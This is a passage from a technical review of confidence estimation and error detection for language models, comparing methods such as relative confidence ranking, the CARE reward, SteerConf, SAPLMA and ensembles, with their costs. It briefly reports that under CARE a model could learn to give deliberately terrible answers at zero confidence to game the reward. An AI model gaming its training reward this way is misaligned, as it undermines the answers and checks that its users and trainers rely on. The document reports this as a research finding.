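Comparing answers to different questions raised the area under the accuracy–coverage curve by an average of 3.5 percentage points over direct rating and 1.7 points over self-consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with an area 0.1 points below self-consistency. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute its small gains to how well it already rated its answers directly. These averages use the best algorithm for each model, but using TrueSkill throughout would change them by less than 0.1 points.

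Comparisons have a convincing advantage over direct rating, since both methods score the same answers and comparisons did better for all five models on both measures. Their advantage over self-consistency is much less certain. Nearly 60% of the total gain comes from Llama 3.1 405B, and without that model the average gain falls from 1.7 to 0.9 points. Self-consistency also has the higher AUROC for three of the five models. It chooses its final answer from 15 samples, so its answers can differ from those in the tournament. The area depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so part of the difference may come from the answers themselves.

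The results also varied by subject. For Llama 3.1 405B, relative confidence did best on scientific questions. In college chemistry it had an area of 0.75, against 0.59 for direct rating and 0.49 for self-consistency. Self-consistency did better on CommonsenseQA, with 0.92 against 0.87 for relative confidence.

More comparisons generally increased the gain over self-consistency. When both methods made five model calls per question, the gain was 0.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. With ten calls, the gains rose to 1.8 and 3.2 points. With fifteen, GPT-4o's gain did not increase further, but Llama's rose to 4.9 points.

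Two further experiments with GPT-4o tested what the model bases its choices on. Asking it to explain each choice lowered the area slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%. When explaining, it sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. Hiding the answers and asking only which question was harder lowered the area to 81.9%, just 2.1 points below direct rating with the answers visible. Much of the signal therefore comes from question difficulty, as it probably does in Meta Ranking. A score based on difficulty helps decide which questions to send to an expert, but it can't detect a careless mistake on an easy question.

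The method needs a pool of other questions, so it suits batches better than a single request from a user. The final scores are relative to the pool, with one answer always getting 0 and another always getting 1, even if all the answers are correct. They are not probabilities, and setting a threshold for a given error rate still requires labelled answers. Shrivastava and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to tune the algorithms on the sets that had enough of them. Finally, if a model is as confident in a false answer as in a correct one, it will choose the false answer just as often, and more comparisons will not reveal the error.

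### Comparing answers during training

A model can also learn from comparisons between questions during training, then state its confidence in a single answer without comparing it to others. Rodriguez and Rohrbach developed such a method, *Cross-question Abstention Reward Estimation* (CARE), in 2026. CARE is one of the two training methods in the earlier example of coverage at 5% risk. The other, RLCR, rewards each stated confidence according to whether that one answer is correct.

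CARE adds a reward that depends on a pool of answers. During training on mathematics, the model answers 12 questions 32 times each, which gives a pool of 384 answers with stated confidences. The program sorts them by confidence. For a given error limit $r$, it finds the threshold $\tau_r$ that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping their error rate within the limit. An answer with confidence $c$ then earns

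$$(2y - 1)\,\operatorname{sign}(c - \tau_r)\,|c - \tau_r|^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Correct answers gain by being above the threshold and wrong ones by being below it. The program repeats this for seven error limits between 0% and 25% and averages the results.

For the ten answers from the first section, the threshold is 0.90 at a 5% limit and 0.60 at a 20% limit. The wrong answer with a confidence of 0.88 is just below the stricter threshold, where it scores +0.0004, and well above the looser one, where it scores −0.078. The penalty depends on how the other answers are scored, because this error does harm only when the system accepts it.

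Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that RLCR pushes each confidence towards 0 or 1. That is true of any single answer, but RLCR's expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being correct. CARE's threshold reward lacks this property. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the thresholds are fixed, the expected reward is $(2p-1)$ times a quantity that grows with the stated confidence $c$. With $p = 0.6$ and a threshold of 0.5, stating 0.6 earns 0.002 on average and stating 1 earns 0.05. Taken alone, the threshold reward therefore favours a confidence of 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and 0 for the rest.

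Two other rewards counteract this by encouraging varied confidence scores. One divides the scale into 100 bins, rewarding scores in bins that hold less than 1% of the pool and penalizing those in fuller bins. The other rewards scores that have few others within 0.01 of them. If the scores have to spread out, the threshold reward is highest when the answers most likely to be correct get the highest scores. Tests with parts of the method removed support this account. Coverage at 5% risk in mathematics fell from 42.4% to 20.1% without the bin reward, to 30.2% without the uniqueness reward, and to 16.3% without the threshold rewards.

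Besides the threshold rewards, the full reward includes terms for correct answers, the right format and, with a small weight, a good Brier score. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach gave the threshold rewards too much weight, the model could learn to give terrible answers with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues had designed RLCR's reward to rule out such deliberate errors.

### Where CARE gains much and where it gains little

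Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B once on mathematics and once on HotpotQA, and tested each version on similar questions and on other subjects. Each cell gives RLCR first and CARE second, in percent:

| Training and test | Coverage at 5% risk | AUROC | Risk–coverage area (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, similar questions | 0.8 → 42.4 | 67.8 → 83.7 | 19.3 → 12.5 | 73.1 → 73.1 |
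| Mathematics, other subjects | 4.9 → 15.9 | 61.5 → 67.3 | 38.7 → 37.7 | 56.6 → 53.6 |
| HotpotQA, similar questions | 34.7 → 74.7 | 78.8 → 80.7 | 6.1 → 4.4 | 86.1 → 87.6 |
| HotpotQA, other subjects | 12.3 → 23.6 | 67.7 → 71.4 | 36.6 → 33.2 | 56.2 → 58.0 |

The improvement in mathematics is large on every measure of ranking. On HotpotQA, coverage at 5% risk more than doubled, but AUROC rose by only two points, probably because coverage at a strict limit is very sensitive to ties. The test accepts or rejects all answers with the same confidence together, and RLCR's model used only a few round numbers. If its highest-confidence group contains slightly too many errors, its coverage is zero. At a 10% limit on HotpotQA, coverage rose only from 87.5% to 93.5%. Finer scores are useful to anyone who has to set a strict threshold, but the doubled coverage does not mean that the model became twice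 as good at recognizing its errors.

The gains were smallest when the model trained on mathematics answered questions on other subjects. Its risk–coverage area improved by one point, but its accuracy fell by three points. When trained on HotpotQA, the rival method BC-Beta, which changes the reward for single answers, had a better risk–coverage area than CARE on other subjects (30.5 against 33.2, where lower is better), mainly because it answered more questions correctly (63.4% against 58.0%). Even after rescaling on labelled data, CARE had a higher calibration error than RLCR on questions similar to those used in training (12.5% against 8.7% in mathematics, and 8.0% against 1.9% on HotpotQA). On other subjects, its calibration error was slightly lower or equal.

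Results were less consistent for a second, smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Training on mathematics raised its coverage on similar questions only from 0% to 0.7% at 5% risk, but from 0% to 37.7% at 10% risk. On other subjects, coverage at 10% risk fell from 33.1% to 26.2%. After training on HotpotQA, coverage at 5% risk rose from 0% to 58.2% on similar questions and fell from 7.8% to 5.0% on other subjects. The Gemma figures are averages of two training runs, and the paper gives no error bars for either model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

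It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from comparing different questions. When the pool contained only the 32 answers to one question, coverage at 5% risk in mathematics was 0%. Rodriguez and Rohrbach attribute this to the pool being too small for a stable threshold. The experiment changed the pool size and the number of questions together, so it cannot separate their effects. Testing a pool of 32 answers to 32 different questions would have separated them. Two other methods from 2026, RLSR and ORCE, also reward confidence by comparing answers, and adapted versions of both had 0% coverage at 5% risk in the same test. Comparing answers is therefore not enough by itself, though the original methods might have done better than these adaptations.

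Larger pools did not help either. With 2,304 answers from the same training step, coverage was 28.7% in mathematics, although results on other subjects improved a little. With 5,000 or 10,000 answers collected over several steps, coverage fell back to 0%. Many of those answers came from earlier versions of the model, so the thresholds no longer fitted the model's current confidences.

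## Which methods do best when tested side by side?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and chose which others to compare it with. A few larger studies compare many methods on the same models and questions. In the broadest one for black-box methods, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 open questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and 500 questions from the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. They used another 50 questions per dataset for tuning. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and GPT-5.1 graded the open answers against references.

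The table gives the range of results within each family of methods. Each method's figure is an average over the four models and, for open questions, over the three datasets:

| Family | Open questions: AUROC | ECE | Multiple choice: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one reply | 0.70–0.77 | 0.14–0.25 | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Stated confidence, five replies merged | 0.79–0.83 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.78–0.85 | 0.06–0.16 |
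| Comparing five answers | 0.76–0.78 | 0.12–0.21 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Comparing explanations | 0.70–0.76 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.50–0.86 | 0.13–0.22 |
| Discussion between several agents | 0.72–0.79 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.10–0.14 |
| Hybrids of several signals | 0.78–0.83 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.10–0.12 |

The calibration errors are harder to compare across methods than the AUROCs. Many methods that compare answers don't produce a probability, so their calibration depends on how the tuning step converts their scores into probabilities.

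### What five replies add

The clearest improvement comes from asking the model for an answer and a confidence five times instead of once. The program groups the five answers by meaning, averages the stated confidences in each group, and picks the answer whose group has the highest average. On open questions, this raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.09 for all four confidence prompts. It also beat every method that only compares the five answers, so the stated confidences add information beyond how much the answers agree.

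Part of the advantage may come from finer scores. Five answers allow only seven combinations of group sizes, so count-based semantic entropy can take at most seven values. The graph measures avoid this limit by using degrees of similarity, but they still reached only 0.78. The two versions also did not score exactly the same answers, because the merged method chooses its own final answers, which were about one percentage point more accurate than those from a single reply.

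The distribution prompt of Wang, Ma and Liu, which asks for all plausible answers with probabilities that sum to 1, did best among the one-reply prompts. Its AUROC was 0.77, close to the best result from comparing five answers. Hedging words did worst, at 0.70.

The highest AUROC on open questions, 0.826, came from a hybrid called SteerConf. It asks the same question under several prompts that push the model to be more cautious or more confident. If $\mu$ is the average stated confidence, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\kappa$ the share of replies that give the most common answer, the score is

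$$\mu \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu} \cdot \kappa$$

Suppose five prompts produce confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.09, so the score is 0.8 × 0.90 × 0.8, or 0.58. The score penalizes a model for changing its confidence as prompted or for changing its answer.

SteerConf's lead is too small to matter. The distribution prompt with five merged replies scored 0.825, the two-guess prompt with merged replies 0.820, and a simplified version of DiNCo 0.817. With 500 questions per dataset, the standard error of these averages is roughly 0.01. The methods differ more in calibration, with an average error of 0.09 for the distribution prompt with merged replies and 0.16 for SteerConf. On CoQA, SteerConf's calibration error for GPT-5-mini was 0.44, probably because the model followed the most cautious prompt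 too closely.

DiNCo's good result contrasts with Wang and Stengel-Eskin's own test, in which their text-only version ranked GPT-4.1's answers on SimpleQA worse than plain agreement did. The simplified version collects rival answers and their confidences in a single prompt, so the two tests used slightly different methods.

Among the methods that compare answers, those using an entailment model tended to do slightly better than those using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. SelfCheckGPT and the degree score both had an AUROC of 0.78, while the two embedding methods had 0.77. Wang and Zhang suggest that two answers can have similar embeddings and still conflict on a date or a name, and that an entailment model is more likely to detect the conflict.

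More elaborate methods did not do better. A method that checks whether the steps of several lines of reasoning match had an AUROC of 0.70 on open questions and 0.50 on multiple choice. One weakness is that two valid arguments for the same answer can have quite different steps. When agents discuss a question, those in the minority may switch to the majority's wrong answer.

Wang and Zhang also varied the number of samples for Qwen3-4B. With more samples, AUROC generally rose for methods that compare answers but fluctuated without steady improvement for stated confidence. Sampling five stated confidences instead of one clearly helps, but there is little evidence here that sampling more than five helps further.

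### When the answer choices are known

On multiple-choice questions, the two best methods were designed for that format. *T3*, with an AUROC of 0.858, has the model write an explanation for each option and then compare the explanations. *UF*, with 0.856, multiplies the model's certainty about the question by how consistently it picks the chosen option. It measures certainty by the spread of the model's sampled answers. It measures consistency by replacing the chosen option's text with "all other options are wrong" and checking whether the model picks it again.

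T3 can make the answers it is supposed to assess less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 78% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but 66% with T3, perhaps because seeing a case for every option made it harder to pick the right one. The two-guess prompt with five merged replies had an AUROC of 0.848 without this problem, so the specialized methods gain very little over it. Semantic entropy, the only method in the multiple-choice test that relied solely on comparing samples, had an AUROC of 0.69.

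### The best method depends on the model

Averages over four models hide a large reversal. These are AUROCs averaged over the three sets of open questions:

| Model | Distribution prompt, one reply | Degree score, five samples | Distribution prompt, five replies merged | SteerConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
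| GPT-5-mini | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

For the first three models, comparing five answers works better than using a single stated distribution. For GPT-5-mini, the single distribution does better by seven points, and merging five distributions does not help. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies the wording of its answers more, which would make methods based on similarity less reliable. One model is too few to conclude that stated confidence works better for stronger models in general. GPT-5-mini also made only about 25 errors on CoQA, so the standard error of a single AUROC there is around 0.05.

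### Adding word probabilities to the comparison

Wang and Zhang's test leaves out white-box methods. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 white-box and black-box methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, and also ran the black-box ones on DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval (164 programming problems with automatic tests). Lin and colleagues' two graph measures, the degree score and the eigenvalue score, ranked highest overall for direct answers. The probability of the whole answer came next, ahead of P(True) and stated confidence.

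The AUROCs on TriviaQA show how much this order depends on the model. The models answered directly, without written reasoning:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
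| Degree score | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

P(True) was the best method for Qwen3-4B but no better than chance for Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size. The degree score is safer for someone who can't test first, because its AUROC was at least 0.70 on every model except DeepSeek-V3, the largest in the study. On TriviaQA with DeepSeek-V3, the degree score reached only 0.57, and none of the seven methods tested exceeded 0.58. Tan and colleagues found that large models often repeat the same wrong answer, which probably explains these low scores.

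The overall ranking is less trustworthy than the individual AUROCs because it averages seven measures, several of which depend on how accurate the answers are, and the methods apparently did not all score the same answers. On GSM8K without reasoning, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve for Qwen3-4B was 0.04 with the degree score and 0.38 with P(True). If a share $a$ of the answers is correct, a perfect ranking has an area of about $a(1 - \ln a)$. The degree score's results imply an accuracy of 4%, at which even a perfect ranking would have an area of only about 0.17, so P(True) must have scored a more accurate set of answers.

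Eccentricity also seems to have the wrong sign. Its AUROCs on TriviaQA were 0.26 to 0.37 for the four small models, and reversing the order of its scores would make them 0.63 to 0.74. It averaged 0.77 in Wang and Zhang's test, so its last place in the ranking probably reflects an error in the code.

On GSM8K mathematics problems, having Qwen3-1.7B write out its reasoning raised the degree score's AUROC from 0.46 to 0.88 and sequence probability's from 0.47 to 0.71. Written reasoning also raised the model's accuracy from roughly 2% to 70%, so the test without it contained few correct answers to rank. Five methods or variants designed for written reasoning reached AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.57 on TriviaQA and GSM8K, far below those from simply comparing the answers.

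### Reading the model's internal states

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers more tasks, testing 16 detectors on 17 datasets with two Llama and two Qwen3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the detectors scored the same stored answers, and those that needed repeated sampling used the same five samples. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the study excluded cases where a model declined to answer.

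The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models. SAPLMA is a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal states:

| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | Summaries | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62–0.68 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.54–0.61 | 0.50–0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.63–0.74 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.60–0.68 |
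| Perplexity | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.54–0.68 | 0.66–0.83 |
| P(True) | 0.68–0.77 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.59–0.64 | 0.62–0.77 | 0.60–0.79 |
| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.60–0.73 | 0.86–0.93 |

On question answering, the best detector for every model was one trained on the model's internal states. SAPLMA's largest lead was in tool use, where the model has to call a program with the right arguments. On summaries, no detector reached 0.70 for any model. A single confidence stated by the model was a weak detector throughout.

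SAPLMA had an advantage over the other four methods because it was trained on labelled answers to questions very similar to the test questions. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. The results therefore apply to users who can label answers from their own task. Access to internal states does not guarantee a good result. CCS, which looks for a direction in the internal states that separates true statements from false ones, scored only 0.54 to 0.62 on question answering, well below perplexity.

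The weakest scores may be inflated. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main results is below 0.50, although dozens lie between 0.50 and 0.55. Useless detectors should sometimes score below 0.50, so the study may have reported each result in whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. This would hardly affect the scores of the leading methods.

### What holds across the tests

The next table puts the three comparisons next to each other. Each range covers four models, and the conditions differ too much for an average across columns to mean anything:

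| Method | Access | Wang and Zhang | Ou and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conditions* | | Three open question sets, with reasoning | TriviaQA, direct answers, small models | Eight question-answering sets |
| Perplexity | White-box | – | 0.61–0.82 | 0.67–0.76 |
| P(True) | White-box | – | 0.49–0.86 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Stated confidence, one reply | Black-box | 0.67–0.77 | 0.52–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
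| Stated distribution, five replies merged | Black-box | 0.81–0.84 | – | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | Black-box | 0.75–0.80 | 0.65–0.83 | 0.63–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | Either | 0.72–0.78 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Degree score | Black-box | 0.75–0.80 | 0.70–0.84 | – |
| SteerConf | Black-box | 0.79–0.85 | – | – |
| SAPLMA | White-box, with labels | – | – | 0.74–0.81 |
| Cross-query ranking | Either | – | – | – |

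SelfCheckGPT beat a single stated confidence in 10 of the 12 pairings of a test and a model. The two exceptions involved GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B. Methods that measure degrees of similarity between answers also tend to beat semantic entropy, which sorts answers into separate groups. A score of this kind did better in seven of eight comparisons and practically tied in the eighth. Semantic entropy is still a common baseline, but beating it alone is not a very hard test for a new method.

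Perplexity did better than P(True) in all four comparisons on Llama models, but P(True) did better in three of four on Qwen models. A user can't tell from published averages which method will do better on their model, and a small labelled test on that model is more informative.

Results for the same method on the same model can also differ between studies. For P(True) on Llama-3.2-3B, Ou and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.49 on TriviaQA, while Li and colleagues found an average of 0.68 across their question-answering tests. For this model's stated confidence on TriviaQA, Ou and colleagues found 0.52, while Hobelsberger and colleagues found 0.70 in their four-method comparison. Prompts and grading can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

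The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues reports prediction rejection ratios, so its figures do not fit in the table. In that benchmark, word probabilities did much worse on long outputs than on short ones. The three tests above used mostly short answers, so they probably favour perplexity.

None of these benchmarks includes cross-query ranking, so the evidence for Meta Ranking and for tournaments between questions still comes from the papers that proposed them. Adding these methods would be easy, since Wang and Zhang's 50 tuning questions per dataset could supply the reference pairs for Meta Ranking, and a batch of 500 questions is large enough for a tournament.

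### Combining several scores

If the best method changes with the model and the task, one option is to combine several methods. Averaging their scores can rank answers better than any single score when the methods make different mistakes. Suppose one score gives two correct answers 0.9 and 0.4 and a wrong answer 0.5, while another gives the same answers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Each score ranks one correct answer above the wrong one and one below it, for an AUROC of 0.5. The averages are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55, which rank both correct answers above the wrong one, for an AUROC of 1.

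Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested a weighted version of this idea and released it in a software toolkit called UQLM. With $K$ confidence scores $s_k$ between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

The toolkit uses a set of graded answers to tune the weights of its components, which include agreement between samples, semantic entropy, token probabilities and the verdicts of prompted judges. It can choose the weights that maximize AUROC and then set a threshold, or choose the weights and threshold together to maximize F1.

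The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each question had one answer to assess and 15 further samples. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned the weights on four fifths of a dataset, tested them on the rest, and repeated this five times. These are the F1 scores for Gemini, with the best single score of each type:

| Dataset | Comparing samples | Token probabilities | Prompted judge | Ensemble |
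|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| NQ-Open (search questions) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

F1 here measures how well the system accepts correct answers, not how well it flags wrong ones. Gemini answered 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so accepting every answer would already give an F1 of 0.82. On NQ-Open, where Gemini answered 28% correctly, accepting every answer would give 0.44.

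The ensemble beat the best single score on one dataset, tied on two and lost slightly on three. By AUROC, it ranked first or second on four of the six. It can't do worse than its best component on the tuning data, because the search could give that component all the weight, but it can on new questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because the best single score for each dataset is chosen after the results are in, while a user has to choose beforehand. The ensemble is therefore mainly useful for avoiding a bad score, and offers little gain over a good one.

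The prompted judges contributed little. On SVAMP, the better judge had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy. Each judge could return only 0, 0.5 or 1, and newer models may judge better.

Other ways of combining scores can fail even with labelled data. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried logistic regression, a standard method that learns to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs, and most of the individual scores outperformed it. Fixed weights need no labels, but they can't adapt when one component is bad. BSDetector weights agreement at 0.7 and the model's verdict on its own answer at 0.3. In Wang and Zhang's test, its AUROC was 0.78, no better than the degree score alone. In Ou and colleagues' test, it reached 0.93 for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with written reasoning, but only 0.45 for Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA, where the degree score reached 0.81.

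A tuned ensemble may also lose its advantage on a new subject. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned and tested each ensemble on the same dataset, so their results don't show whether this happens. An ensemble learns only about ten weights, so it should be less prone to memorizing its training questions than the predictors of Damani and colleagues, which transferred badly. But the useful components differ between datasets. For Gemini, the probability of the least likely token was among the best scores on NQ-Open and among the weaker ones on GSM8K, so weights tuned on one dataset would probably work poorly on the other.

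## What does each method cost to run?

Running a detector can require tokens that a model writes, tokens that it reads, extra model calls, labelled examples that someone has to prepare, and waiting time for the user. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models Using Diversion Decoding* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the *expansion ratio*. It is 1 for methods based on word probabilities, which need only the original answer, and 10 for methods that draw ten samples. The ratio doesn't count the tokens a model reads, which are the main resource that some methods use.

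A language model usually takes longer to generate text than to process a prompt of the same length. It can process all of the prompt's tokens together in one pass, but each token it generates depends on the one before it, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 sequential passes. According to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), these passes account for most of the computation in sampling methods and cause delays that are too long for many interactive systems. A server can generate ten samples in parallel, which shortens the wait, but it still has to do the computation for all ten.

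### A worked case

Suppose a question has 300 tokens and the answer has 500. The table shows what each detector adds to the cost of that answer, excluding the short instructions in each prompt. In the last column, the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before every answer, and the detector reads only the answers.

| Method | Extra calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Written, with long reasoning |
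|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P(True) | 1 | 800 | 1 | 1 |
| P(True) with five other samples shown | 6 | 4,800 | 2,501 | 27,501 |
| Ten extra samples | 10 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| Meta Ranking, five references | 5 | 8,000 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Relative confidence, ten comparisons | 10 | 16,000 | about 150 | about 150 |
| Judge that writes 1,000 tokens before its verdict | 1 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

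Meta Ranking uses 8,000 input tokens because each of its five prompts contains two questions and two answers. Relative confidence estimation uses prompts of the same size, so the 5, 10 or 15 comparisons per question that Shrivastava and colleagues tested would use 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 input tokens. Asking for an explanation with each choice would add many output tokens without improving the results.

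Only the basic form of P(True) takes little compute. Adding 20 solved examples of the same size raises its input to 16,800 tokens, though a server can store the processed examples and reuse them for every question. Another version shows the model its other samples, which it must generate first. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) counts five extra generations and one further pass for this version, compared with ten generations for the entropy methods.

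If a written token costs five times as much as a read one, the original answer costs as much as reading 2,800 tokens. Ten extra samples cost ten times as much as the original answer, relative confidence about six times, Meta Ranking about three times, the reasoning judge about twice, and P(True) less than a third. These figures assume the same model throughout, so Meta Ranking costs less if a small model makes the comparisons.

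Answer length can reverse this order. For a five-token name, ten samples and five Meta Ranking comparisons take about the same compute, and sampling takes several times less if the program processes the question only once. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, ten samples still take ten times as much compute as the original answer, while Meta Ranking takes less than a third as much. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) therefore calls sampling particularly prohibitive for reasoning models. It also cites earlier work that found that the length of a model's reasoning, which takes no extra compute to obtain, is a sign of uncertainty.

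Sampling also requires comparing the answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and the graph measures always compare every pair in both directions, which takes 90 entailment checks. Semantic entropy compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so it takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and 90 if they all differ.

Zhao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both treat the entailment model's computation as minor compared with generation. That is reasonable when the model generating the answers is large, but less obvious when it is small. At 1,000 tokens per check, an entailment model with 400 million parameters would process 90,000 tokens over 90 checks. This would take about as much arithmetic as a model with 7 billion parameters needs to write the ten answers. The entailment model would still finish much sooner, because it only processes existing text rather than generating new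 text.

### Measured costs

Papers report few running times, mostly rough ones. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, logged runs about 75 to 80 minutes apart on a single GPU. Each run covered 250 school mathematics problems, with three to ten samples per problem. That spacing works out to about 18 to 19 seconds per problem, but they warn that other jobs may have run on the same machine.

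Liu and colleagues timed Meta Ranking as a detector but published the results only in a bar chart without values. They give hours for a different use, filtering 52,000 training examples. Meta Ranking with Phi-2 took 5.9 hours, and another filter that grades with two 7-billion-parameter models took 11.7 hours.

The most detailed cost figures are for probes of a model's internal states. The probe in *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores separate parts of an answer, runs in less than 50 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds to generate the answer. Most of the expense comes from building the probe. For each model, the researchers generated 21 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, which took about 40 GPU-hours, and paid about $1,000 for another model to split the answers into claims and check them. Training the probe took another 5 to 9 hours. A detector that samples ten answers per question could check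 42,000 questions with the same 420,000 answers, so a probe like this makes sense for a busy service but not for a few hundred questions.

### Getting more from fewer samples

Some methods, such as Cao and colleagues' multiple-choice method, need fewer samples because they use each one better. With Qwen2.5-32B, some other methods needed up to sixteen samples to match the results this method got with two extra samples. In the worked case, two samples and a final letter take 1,001 written tokens, while sixteen samples take 8,000.

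Drawing fewer samples makes the estimate of semantic entropy too low. If a model has ten equally likely answers with different meanings, the true entropy is 2.30, but five samples can contain at most five meanings, so the estimate can't exceed 1.61. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including those not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, a classic method of this kind, uses the meanings that occur only once. If three of five samples agree and the other two each have a different meaning, the chance that the next sample brings a new meaning is about 2/5. The paper found that the corrected entropy was more accurate, and that the estimated number of meanings flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many leading methods.

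Repeated answers also waste samples. If a model gives one short answer with probability 0.9, on average nine of ten samples will be that answer. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) note that such duplicates are common for short answers and that scores vary considerably from run to run. They instead use beam search, which does not return the same text twice.

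Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, use statistical smoothing for a related task that takes much more compute. They follow one line of reasoning and, at each token or sentence, sample many continuations to see which final answers the model would reach from there. The sampling took 1.77 billion tokens for 100 multiple-choice questions and two small models, or about 9 million per question for each model. The distribution of final answers mostly changes slowly along the text, apart from a few sharp jumps, so their program finds the jumps and pools the answer counts from neighbouring positions between them.

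With measurements four tokens apart, smoothing across neighbouring positions made 5 samples per position about as accurate as 25 without it, and 30 about as accurate as 100. At 100 samples smoothing no longer helped, and around the largest jumps it was slightly worse than the raw counts. The method estimates how a model's answers shift during reasoning and was not tested as an error detector. A detector that samples only complete answers has no neighbouring positions to smooth across.

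### Predicting semantic entropy without sampling

A *semantic entropy probe* moves the sampling to a training stage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kossen and colleagues in 2024. Building one takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each of many training questions and compute the semantic entropy.
2. Label each question as having high or low entropy.
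3. Train a simple classifier to predict that label from the model's internal states.

For a new question, the probe needs only one pass through the model and no extra samples. Training it requires no known correct answers, because the labels come from how much the model's own answers disagree. *Semantic Self-Distillation* argues that predicting a single number discards information about which answers the model might give. Its method instead predicts a distribution over meanings and uses a formula to compute the entropy from it.

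Cao and colleagues trained a similar probe to predict their multiple-choice confidence score. For Qwen2.5-32B, its Brier score was about as good as a correctness-trained probe's when the test data resembled the training data. On different data, it was substantially better than the scores of both the correctness-trained probe and a semantic entropy probe. This is encouraging for users without correctness labels, though such a probe will probably still miss errors the model repeats.

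Another way to avoid live sampling is to store past results. Pishehvar and colleagues ran the full procedure on 150 mathematics problems, then predicted the outcome for each new problem from the most similar stored ones. This replaces all the samples with one calculation that takes little compute. However, its AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was only 0.61, compared with 0.87 for live sampling, evidently because problems with similar wording can differ a lot in difficulty.

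### When does a detector pay for itself?

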